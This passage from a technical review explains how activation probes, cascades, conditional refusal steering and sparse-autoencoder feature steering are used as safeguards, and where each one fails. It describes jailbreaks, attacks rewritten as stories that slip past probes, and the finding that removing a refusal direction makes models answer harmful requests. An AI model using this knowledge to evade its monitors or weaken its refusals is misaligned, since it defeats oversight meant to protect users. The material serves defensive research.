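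An *attention probe* gives some tokens more weight than others. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activation for each token j through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe then uses one learned vector, v, to compute the token's score and another, q, to compute that score's weight.

score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

Both sums run over all tokens in the prompt. The software can keep them as running totals, so the work per token does not grow with prompt length. A probe usually has several pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds up their results.

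In the example, suppose q·yⱼ is 3 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. The score for the short prompt rises to 4.0, but the score for the long one is still −0.77. Attention raises the length at which the probe fails from 120 tokens to about 2,000, which helps little when prompts can be hundreds of times longer.

The design that Google calls *MultiMax* drops the average and keeps only the highest token score for each head:

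score = maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

The harmful passage now scores 5 no matter how much text surrounds it. But a single harmless token with an unusually high score can trigger a false alarm, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in a million scored that high at random, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

The *max of rolling means* is a compromise. It computes an average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

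score = maxₜ [Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)]

Here the sums cover only the ten tokens ending at position t. A harmful passage of 20 tokens fills at least one window, so it still scores 5. As in the Claude probe, averaging over neighbouring tokens also makes a single stray score less likely to trigger an alarm.

### Training on short prompts, testing on other kinds

The direct solution is to train on long prompts, and an attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and loading them in pieces made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore left long prompts out of the training data for their other probes and looked for a design that could detect long attacks without that training.

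Google's researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks. They chose thresholds using a separate validation set of short attacks and short ordinary prompts. They then tested the probes on nine kinds of data, four of which appeared in neither training nor validation. The other kinds also differed somewhat between stages. For example, the ordinary prompts used for testing were all about coding, but none of those used for validation were.

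The long prompts combined a short request with public code on a related subject. Two other test sets contained disguised attacks. The researchers made one by applying published jailbreak methods to short attacks. For the other, which they call automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so another model checked that each rewritten request still produced a harmful answer.

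The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text filter. All four probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations.

| Test data | Kind seen in training? | Average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling means | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, wrongly flagged** | | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
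| Short, about security | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long, ordinary | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn, about security | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
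| Existing jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | | 6.18% | 3.53% | 5.35% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error reflects how much each type of mistake matters to Google. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions 2. The researchers also used these weights to set the probes' thresholds.

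### Which shifts the new designs handled

The results for long prompts match the arithmetic. The averaging probe and the attention probe missed most long attacks, although they caught most short ones. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe's weakness on long prompts as too many false alarms, but in their results it raised none and missed 87.9% of attacks. MultiMax caught nearly every attack but raised false alarms, and a version with twenty heads wrongly flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. The rolling-means probe kept both error rates low, so the researchers selected it for further work.

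The new designs helped much less with the other shifts. The rolling-means probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the attacks rewritten as stories. The attention probe did about as well as the rolling-means probe on the rewritten attacks and equally well on existing jailbreaks. A harmful passage hidden in a long prompt looks like the short attacks in the training data, so a better way of combining scores can detect it. A request disguised as fiction may produce different activations at every token, which no method of combining scores could correct.

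Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they appear. The false-positive rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably contained about 61 conversations. If so, the rolling-means probe wrongly flagged seven of them and the attention probe two. The table may also understate how well the averaging probe, which is linear, can perform. The researchers had tuned their training method for much larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe did considerably worse than a standard linear classifier from earlier research.

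A probe's error also depends on the random starting point of its training. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. This lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, whereas switching from the averaging probe to the best design lowered it by almost four points. When they simulated repeating the whole procedure, the rolling-means probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time.

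The researchers also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to search for designs. It uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 probes and arrived at designs much like MultiMax without having been shown one. Its final probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, which is not distinguishable from the rolling-means probe's 2.64%. The search used some long prompts to score candidates, so long prompts were not entirely new to the final design.

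### Whether the probe or the language model is better

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash does as a text filter. It also caught existing jailbreaks better and wrongly flagged fewer legitimate security questions. Flash was better at following a conversation and recognizing harmful requests hidden behind a story, and its weighted error was lower. In Kramár and colleagues' results, one version of the probe had an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that this version outperforms all the language models. The probes beat Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models, which had an error of 3.71%.

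The ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5, the rolling-means probe had a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). But with thresholds set for those weights, the probe missed 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of the rewritten ones. Flash gives only a yes or no, so the researchers could not adjust it to those weights in the same way. They tried eight other prompts for the language models, but none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms.

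### Sending doubtful prompts to a language model

Because the two methods make different mistakes, the researchers combined them in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, allow the prompt
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, let the language model decide
- if the score is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt

In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score only leads to a second check. Here a sufficiently high score is enough to flag a prompt.

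The search for good thresholds starts from a setup in which the language model judges every prompt. Prompts then move back to the probe, starting with those that have the highest and lowest scores, and each step takes them from whichever end of the range adds less error per language model call avoided. As in Anthropic's cascades, the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so some of these moves reduce the error. Sending the language model more prompts therefore makes the results worse past a certain point.

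The most accurate cascade in the study sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost, but that figure probably describes a different setting. The probe costs almost nothing, so sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about one twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those prompts are unusually short. A fiftieth would correspond to sending about 2%. An appendix lists the share for the most accurate setting as about 3%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the saving is large at any of these shares.

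The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

The study informed the cyber-misuse probes that Google has put into public versions of Gemini. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to a safeguard. Their automated red team was only a mild test of such adaptation because it had one try at each request and received no feedback. In earlier experiments, they gave the attacking model up to ten rounds with feedback, but this worked no better than ten separate attempts without feedback. They did not examine whether a probe could stop a harmful reply partway through.

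### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a larger shift by training probes on invented conversations and testing them mostly on real ones. The probes were trained to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Most such requests are legitimate, so an alarm would normally lead to closer review rather than a refusal.

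The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in four languages. The first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers had the model generate pairs of situations before writing messages to fit them. They then removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier found too easy. The test data came from six outside collections, five containing text by people and one synthetic, and included medical notes, posts about mental health and attacks by human red-teamers. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's labelling standard for high stakes, although its labels agreed well with those of human labellers on the samples the researchers checked.

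The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The best designs were an attention probe, a similar probe that weights tokens by their own scores, and a plain average. The max of rolling means, which this study introduced in a form without attention, did worse on most of the collections. Google got the opposite result because the data differed. The texts in this study were at most about 4,000 tokens long, and whether a situation is serious often depends on the whole text, whereas a cyberattack can be confined to one sentence of a huge prompt. The best way to combine token scores therefore varies with the data.

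The attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, because it multiplies each of 8,192 numbers by one weight from each of two learned vectors. A separate language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This is the reduction of "six orders of magnitude" reported in the study. The figure excludes the computation that produces Llama's activations, which is reasonable only if Llama is already answering the user.

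The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where every false alarm affects a user.

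Some of the mistakes show that the probe still relied on individual words. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes could lower the score of a serious request, as could placing the request after a harmless one. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost all the language models, and the researchers could not identify why.

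### Adding examples from the setting of use

McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved noticeably after extra training on just 32 examples from the collections used to test them. With more examples, they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself when it was prompted to judge the same texts. The researchers did not give the language models the same extra training, so this doesn't show that probes adapt better than language models.

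Even plentiful training data does not remove the problem. More than half of the sessions used to train Reflection AI's cyber probe came from real deployments. Yet Alfano and colleagues found that, at their stricter threshold, the probe detected 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions, compared with 92.1% of harmful synthetic ones. It also flagged 1.32% of harmless deployment sessions, compared with 0.21% of harmless synthetic ones. The probe kept improving as they added training data, up to about a million labelled passages.

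Those labels covered individual requests and actions. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same design on labels for whole sessions instead, it became much worse at locating harmful requests but slightly better at identifying sessions that contained harm. The simpler session labels may therefore be enough for a system that only needs to send suspicious sessions to a reviewer.

Probes handle some kinds of unfamiliar traffic well. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studied probes that detect whether an AI agent has read malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page. Probes trained only in English worked well on a Chinese copy of the same test, and probes trained only in Chinese worked well on the English version. The probes also kept an AUROC of at least 0.956 under two kinds of adaptive attack, without retraining. Google's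 probes had a harder task because they had to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same subjects.

Updating the model causes a shift even if users behave as before, because it changes the activations that the probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether an unchanged probe stays reliable after a routine update.

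### Do activations contain anything the text does not?

McKenzie and colleagues left open whether reading activations has any advantage besides saving compute. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by training monitors to tell whether a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations that the same model produced when it read a transcript the researchers had paraphrased, reformatted or placed after a new system prompt.

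The monitors with the original activations did best for all four models in the hint test, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. But across both tests, their lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, because a second reading then no longer reproduces what happened in the first. In most cases, a second copy of the model could read the transcript and do nearly as well, but the operator would have to pay for that second reading.

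## Conditional steering: making a model refuse only certain requests

A probe can detect a harmful request, but it doesn't change what the model writes. Steering changes the output, and the simplest way to use it for safety is to add a vector that makes the model refuse. However, the model then refuses harmless requests too. Conditional steering avoids this by adding the vector only when it detects a harmful request.

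### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in the activations largely controls refusal in the chat models they tested. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone with a model's weights can therefore weaken its refusals as easily as strengthen them.

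Later studies from 2025, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can control refusal, as well as a separate direction for harmfulness. A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different kinds of refusal had different directions, but steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Steering with SAE features has the same problem. In one test in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusals of safe requests peaked at about 52%. Choosing a better direction is therefore unlikely to solve this problem on its own.

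### How conditional activation steering works

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a test for whether the model should refuse a request. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors at each layer. The behaviour vector v makes the model refuse, and the condition vector c helps with the test.

To build v, the researchers attached typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") or a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me") to 100 everyday instructions and recorded activations only over these openings. Both kinds of opening followed the same instructions, so v does not reflect the subject of the request. To build c, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with everyday instructions and averaged the activations over each whole prompt. In both cases they subtracted the overall mean and applied principal component analysis, which finds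 the direction in which a set of vectors varies most.

The test projects an activation h onto c and measures the cosine similarity between h and the result. Apart from a small non-linear adjustment, this gives

s = |c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

where the double bars stand for a vector's length. If s falls on the harmful side of a threshold θ, CAST adds αv to the activations at chosen layers.

Because of the absolute value, an activation pointing along c scores the same as one pointing the opposite way. Harmful prompts can score higher than harmless ones at one layer and lower at another. The researchers therefore search over layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison, and keep the combination with the highest F1 on the training prompts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the test flags:

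F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They choose the strength α, and the layers that receive v, by hand.

For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion weights, the search chose layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, and a request counts as harmful if its score is below that threshold. Real activations in this model have 4,096 numbers, but suppose they had three, with c = (1, 0, 0), and a request for insults about a classmate's religion gives h = (0.3, 6, 8). Then c·h is 0.3 and the length of h is about 10, so s is about 0.03, which is below the threshold. CAST therefore adds 1.7 times v at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24. If the activation at layer 15 is (1, 2, −1) and v there is (0.5, −1, 1), the result is (1.85, 0.3, 0.7). A question about which countries use the euro might give (0.6, 6, 8) at layer 7. Its score is about 0.06, which is above the threshold, so CAST adds nothing.

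CAST runs the test only once, while the model reads the prompt, and then steers either every token of the reply or none. If a request looks harmless but leads to a harmful reply, CAST will not catch it.

### Refusal rates before and after

The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage each model refused.

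| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: original | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
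| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and avoided most of the wrongful refusals of harmless ones. It also restored refusals in NeuralDaredevil, whose developer had removed them. But for Zephyr, wrongful refusals rose from 1 to 34 out of 500 prompts. Anthropic's production system refuses about 0.05% of all traffic, so even the smaller increases in the table would be large for a public service.

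The harmless prompts were also easy, because they were everyday instructions and none were chosen to resemble harmful requests. The researchers counted refusals loosely too. They included any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harm", so a reply that helped with a crime but mentioned that it was illegal would have counted as a refusal.

### Combining conditions into rules

Lee, Padhi and colleagues also built separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. An operator can join these with "or", so that the model refuses a request that matches either hate speech or legal opinions, for example. Joining conditions can also add their errors together, so two tests that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests can together flag up to 4%.

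Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This also worked on subjects absent from training, such as gambling and malware, because the model refuses any request that doesn't match the permitted subject. It worked better when the permitted subject was unlike the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech succeeded more often than restricting it to legal opinions. For most subjects, steering enforced the restriction better than a written instruction did. Combining rules that add refusals for some subjects with rules that remove them for others was less reliable, because the rules can conflict.

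### The condition is a classifier

CAST's test does the same job as a probe, so it can make the same kinds of errors. If it misses a request the model should refuse, the model gets no steering, and if it flags a request by mistake, the model refuses something it should have answered.

Choosing the threshold by F1 makes false alarms likely in ordinary use, because the search uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On such a set, a test that catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.95. In real traffic, where harmful requests are rare, nearly all of the test's alarms would be false. An operator can tighten the threshold, but the CAST study did not measure how many harmful requests would then get through.

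CAST can also fail on unfamiliar subjects. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models that solved 79% to 96% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without CAST, and none with it. They think CAST's condition mistook mathematics for harmful requests. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that CAST lowered Llama 3.1's score on the same test from 74.6% to 0.4%, and that many mathematics questions did fall on the harmful side of CAST's threshold.

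Both teams were promoting rival methods and may have tuned CAST less carefully than their own. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) had no steering method to promote, and in *PatchBench* they tuned each method on separate validation data. In their tests, CAST lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by at most 3.4 percentage points. The collapse on mathematics is therefore avoidable, at least on some tests, but an operator would have to know which harmless subjects to check.

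### Setting the strength for each token

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision per prompt. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, make a graded decision for each token at each layer. Their method, DSAS, trains a small probe per layer, whose output g lies between 0 and 1:

h' = (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering. If ordinary steering adds αv, DSAS adds gαv, so a token with g = 0.05 gets 5% of the usual steering vector. Training the probes took only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

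The researchers tested DSAS on toxic language, not refusal. They compared the lowest toxicity each method could reach within fixed limits on lost fluency and knowledge. On Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, toxicity fell from 29.4% to 14.2% with an always-on vector, 11.1% with CAST and 9.8% with the always-on vector scaled by DSAS. But adding a condition doesn't always improve on always-on steering. On the smaller Gemma 2, CAST only reached 14.1%, while the always-on vector reached 4.5% and DSAS 3.5%.

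Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that DSAS depends on its probes. If a probe does no better than chance, its output stays near 0.5, so every token gets about half the steering vector and the steering is no longer conditional.

### Leaving harmless activations alone

AlphaSteer has no explicit threshold. Sheng and colleagues replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a different vector for each activation:

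h' = h + λΔh

Δ is chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. To keep Δh near zero for harmless prompts, Δ acts only on the null space of their activations, meaning the directions in which activations collected from many harmless prompts have almost no component.

For example, suppose the sampled harmless activations are (1, 2, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and a harmful request gives (1, 1, 2). A matrix that ignores the first two numbers and multiplies the refusal vector r by half the third adds nothing to the harmless activations and r to the harmful one. But the matrix is in effect still a classifier, and a harmless request of a kind missing from the sample might give (2, 0, 2) and receive the full refusal vector. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a version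 for models that also read images, and reports that ordinary performance improved as the sample of harmless activations grew.

In the original tests, AlphaSteer raised the share of jailbreaks that three models resisted from 21–48% to 92–98%, with almost no loss on mathematics or general instructions. In a harder test, Canesse and colleagues collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered, then generated variants of each request and harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts not refused.

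| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Always steered | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

AlphaSteer beat CAST on both measures for every model. CAST did better on MMLU, where it lowered scores by 0.1 to 3.4 points, compared with 2.5 to 10.3 for AlphaSteer. A general exam like MMLU can miss refusals of harmless prompts, however. On Llama, CAST barely changed the MMLU score but refused 29% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

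Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, fared worse. Sheng and colleagues had listed them as untested. In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried AlphaSteer on Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 23.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and from 92.2% to 65.8% on the MATH test. The safety benefit was small and inconsistent. One kind of jailbreak succeeded 40% of the time instead of 53%, but two other sets of attacks succeeded slightly more often. Zheng and colleagues were testing AlphaSteer as a rival to their own method, though four of them had also worked on AlphaSteer. The cause of the drop in accuracy is unclear, but AlphaSteer samples harmless activations at the last token of each prompt, and activations over thousands of tokens of reasoning may look quite different.

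### Steering towards a learned boundary

In BarrierSteer, the classifier also determines the direction and size of the correction. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train a small neural network b to give positive scores to activations from safe replies and negative scores to activations from unsafe ones. At each token of the reply, the method enforces a rule borrowed from robot control:

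∇b(h)·u ≥ −αb(h)

Here u is the step from the previous token's activation to the current one, and the left side approximates how much that step changes b. Suppose b is −1, α is 0.01, and the model's own step would lower b by 0.5. The rule requires b to rise by at least 0.01, so BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the activation that achieves this. If the model's own step already satisfies the rule, BarrierSteer leaves the activation unchanged. On a small model, each correction took about 2.4 milliseconds.

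Tran and colleagues found that the adaptive correction stopped more attacks than using the same classifier to switch a fixed vector on and off. With the full method, the success rate of nine known kinds of attack on Ministral-8B fell from 51.2% to 0.8%. The classifier had trained on the same kinds of attack, though with different harmful requests. An adaptive attack that the researchers kept out of training still succeeded 19.6% of the time on Ministral-8B, down from 74%, and 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, down from 70%.

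Raising α strengthens the defence but makes the model refuse more harmless requests. At α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded 2.7% of the time on Qwen2-1.5B. However, the model also refused 77% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 28% without steering. Even at the usual setting of 0.01, that model's GSM8K score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Three other steering methods caused nearly the same drop, as did a much smaller α, so something in the shared set-up may be responsible.

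Tran and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their corrections move activations towards the region that the classifier marks as safe. This does not guarantee protection against harmful replies that the classifier mistakes for safe ones.

### A changed answer instead of a block

When a test detects a harmful request, an operator could block it and display a fixed message. CAST usually produces a similar short refusal, but less reliably than a block, which takes effect on every detected request. Danube 3 refused only 77% of harmful prompts even when the researchers added the refusal vector every time.

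Steering is more useful if the changed answer is better than a block. Kwon and colleagues use a second vector, built from the difference between refusals that give a reason and a safe alternative and refusals that give neither. As the reply goes on, the refusal vector weakens and the second vector strengthens. On Llama 3.1, the share of replies to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. Qwen 2.5 already offered one in 84.3% of replies and did not improve. The extra text also gave Llama more chances to make mistakes, and the share of replies whose alternative contained unsafe material rose from about 2% to about 13%.

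Kwon and colleagues' condition measures whether the model already leans towards refusing. This avoids CAST's failure on mathematics, and 96% of the prompts that triggered it on Llama were harmful. But it does little about harmful requests that the model fails to recognise as harmful, and refusal rates barely moved. Kwon and colleagues concede that rewriting a refusal afterwards may give better answers if the operator can run a second round of generation. A text filter could trigger that rewrite, so steering's particular advantage is that it changes the answer in a single pass.

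### Against prompts and text filters

Comparisons with prompting give mixed results. Zheng and colleagues tested a written reminder to behave responsibly, placed before and after the user's message. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the success rate of one jailbreak method to 9%, compared with 40% under AlphaSteer, and kept the MATH score at 91%. Tran and colleagues found that a similar reminder made no difference against the adaptive attack on Ministral-8B, while BarrierSteer helped considerably. On Llama 2, the reminder stopped the attack about as well as BarrierSteer, but the model then refused 68% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer.

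None of these studies compares conditional steering with a text filter at equal false-positive rates. Canesse and colleagues use a text classifier, WildGuard, but only to score the replies. A simple experiment for CAST would set the condition and the filter to cause wrong refusals equally often on the same harmless traffic, then count the harmful answers that get through each. DSAS, AlphaSteer and BarrierSteer can alter an answer slightly without turning it into a refusal, so testing them fairly would also require counting the harmless answers that got worse. For detection alone, the nearest evidence is Alfano and colleagues' comparison of a probe with text filters, but their probe was far more elaborate than CAST's condition, which for Hermes 2 Pro is one vector and one threshold at one layer.

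## Feature editing with sparse autoencoders

CAST, AlphaSteer and similar methods need a refusal vector, which researchers build from examples chosen for that purpose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from ordinary, unlabelled text, and a developer can then search them for one that matches the behaviour they want to change. This would make new behaviours easy to control, provided changing a feature has the effect its description suggests.

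### How the network learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one number per feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own vector d, a column of W_d. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by that feature's number in z and adds the results.

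Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give the usual training loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the numbers in z, so the network keeps a feature at zero unless using it reduces the error enough to outweigh the added penalty. A larger β leaves fewer features active. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler rule, which keeps the 32 largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero. Its SAE had 24,576 features, eight times the count of numbers in each activation.

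A small example could have activations of three numbers and four features, with these vectors:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0, 0.6, −0.8)

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of h with each vector, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. For h = (3, −1, 2), this gives z = (2, 0, 1, 0). If the decoder has no offset, it returns 2d₁ + d₃ = (2, 0, 1). The reconstruction error is h − ĥ = (1, −1, 1), whose squared length is 3. With β = 0.1, the loss is 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.3.

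### Changing one feature

To edit a feature, a developer encodes the activation, sets that feature's number to a fixed value (called *clamping*), and decodes the result. The decoder's output lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture, so the developer can add this reconstruction error back before passing the activation to the next layer.

Clamping the fourth feature to 5 changes z to (2, 0, 1, 5). The decoder now returns (2, 3, −3), and adding back the error gives (3, 2, −2). The same result comes from adding 5d₄ to the original activation. In general, when the error is added back,

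h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping is therefore a form of steering whose strength depends on how active the feature already is. Clamping the first feature to 5 adds only 3d₁, because its activation was already 2. Clamping a feature to a high value changes every token, including those where the feature was inactive. In this respect it resembles the always-on steering that made models refuse harmless requests.

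### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration came from Anthropic in May 2024. Its researchers had trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model, as they described on the company's interpretability research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. One feature became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. When the researchers turned the feature up, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge. The public could talk to this version for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024).

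The demonstration showed that adjusting one feature among millions could change a large model's behaviour in a recognisable way. But a safeguard also has to leave other behaviour unchanged, and the demonstration did not, because the model kept mentioning a bridge.

### Steering against social bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and political ideology. Researchers added each feature's vector at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

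Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU scores, and this range was the same for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and some settings made the model unusable. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions.

Many features also changed answers on subjects they did not seem to be about. The table lists some of the changes Anthropic reported within the safe range.

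| Feature turned up | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Choice of anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Choice of anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Choice of anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did. A developer who tested the anti-abortion feature only on questions about abortion would have missed this. Turning up the feature for "awareness" of gender bias also had an unexpected effect, making the answers more biased.

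Two features worked better. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A feature for neutrality also lowered bias in all nine categories, but slightly reduced accuracy.

These measurements are noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question. In a small additional experiment, written instructions had about as many side effects as feature steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

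### Steering towards refusal

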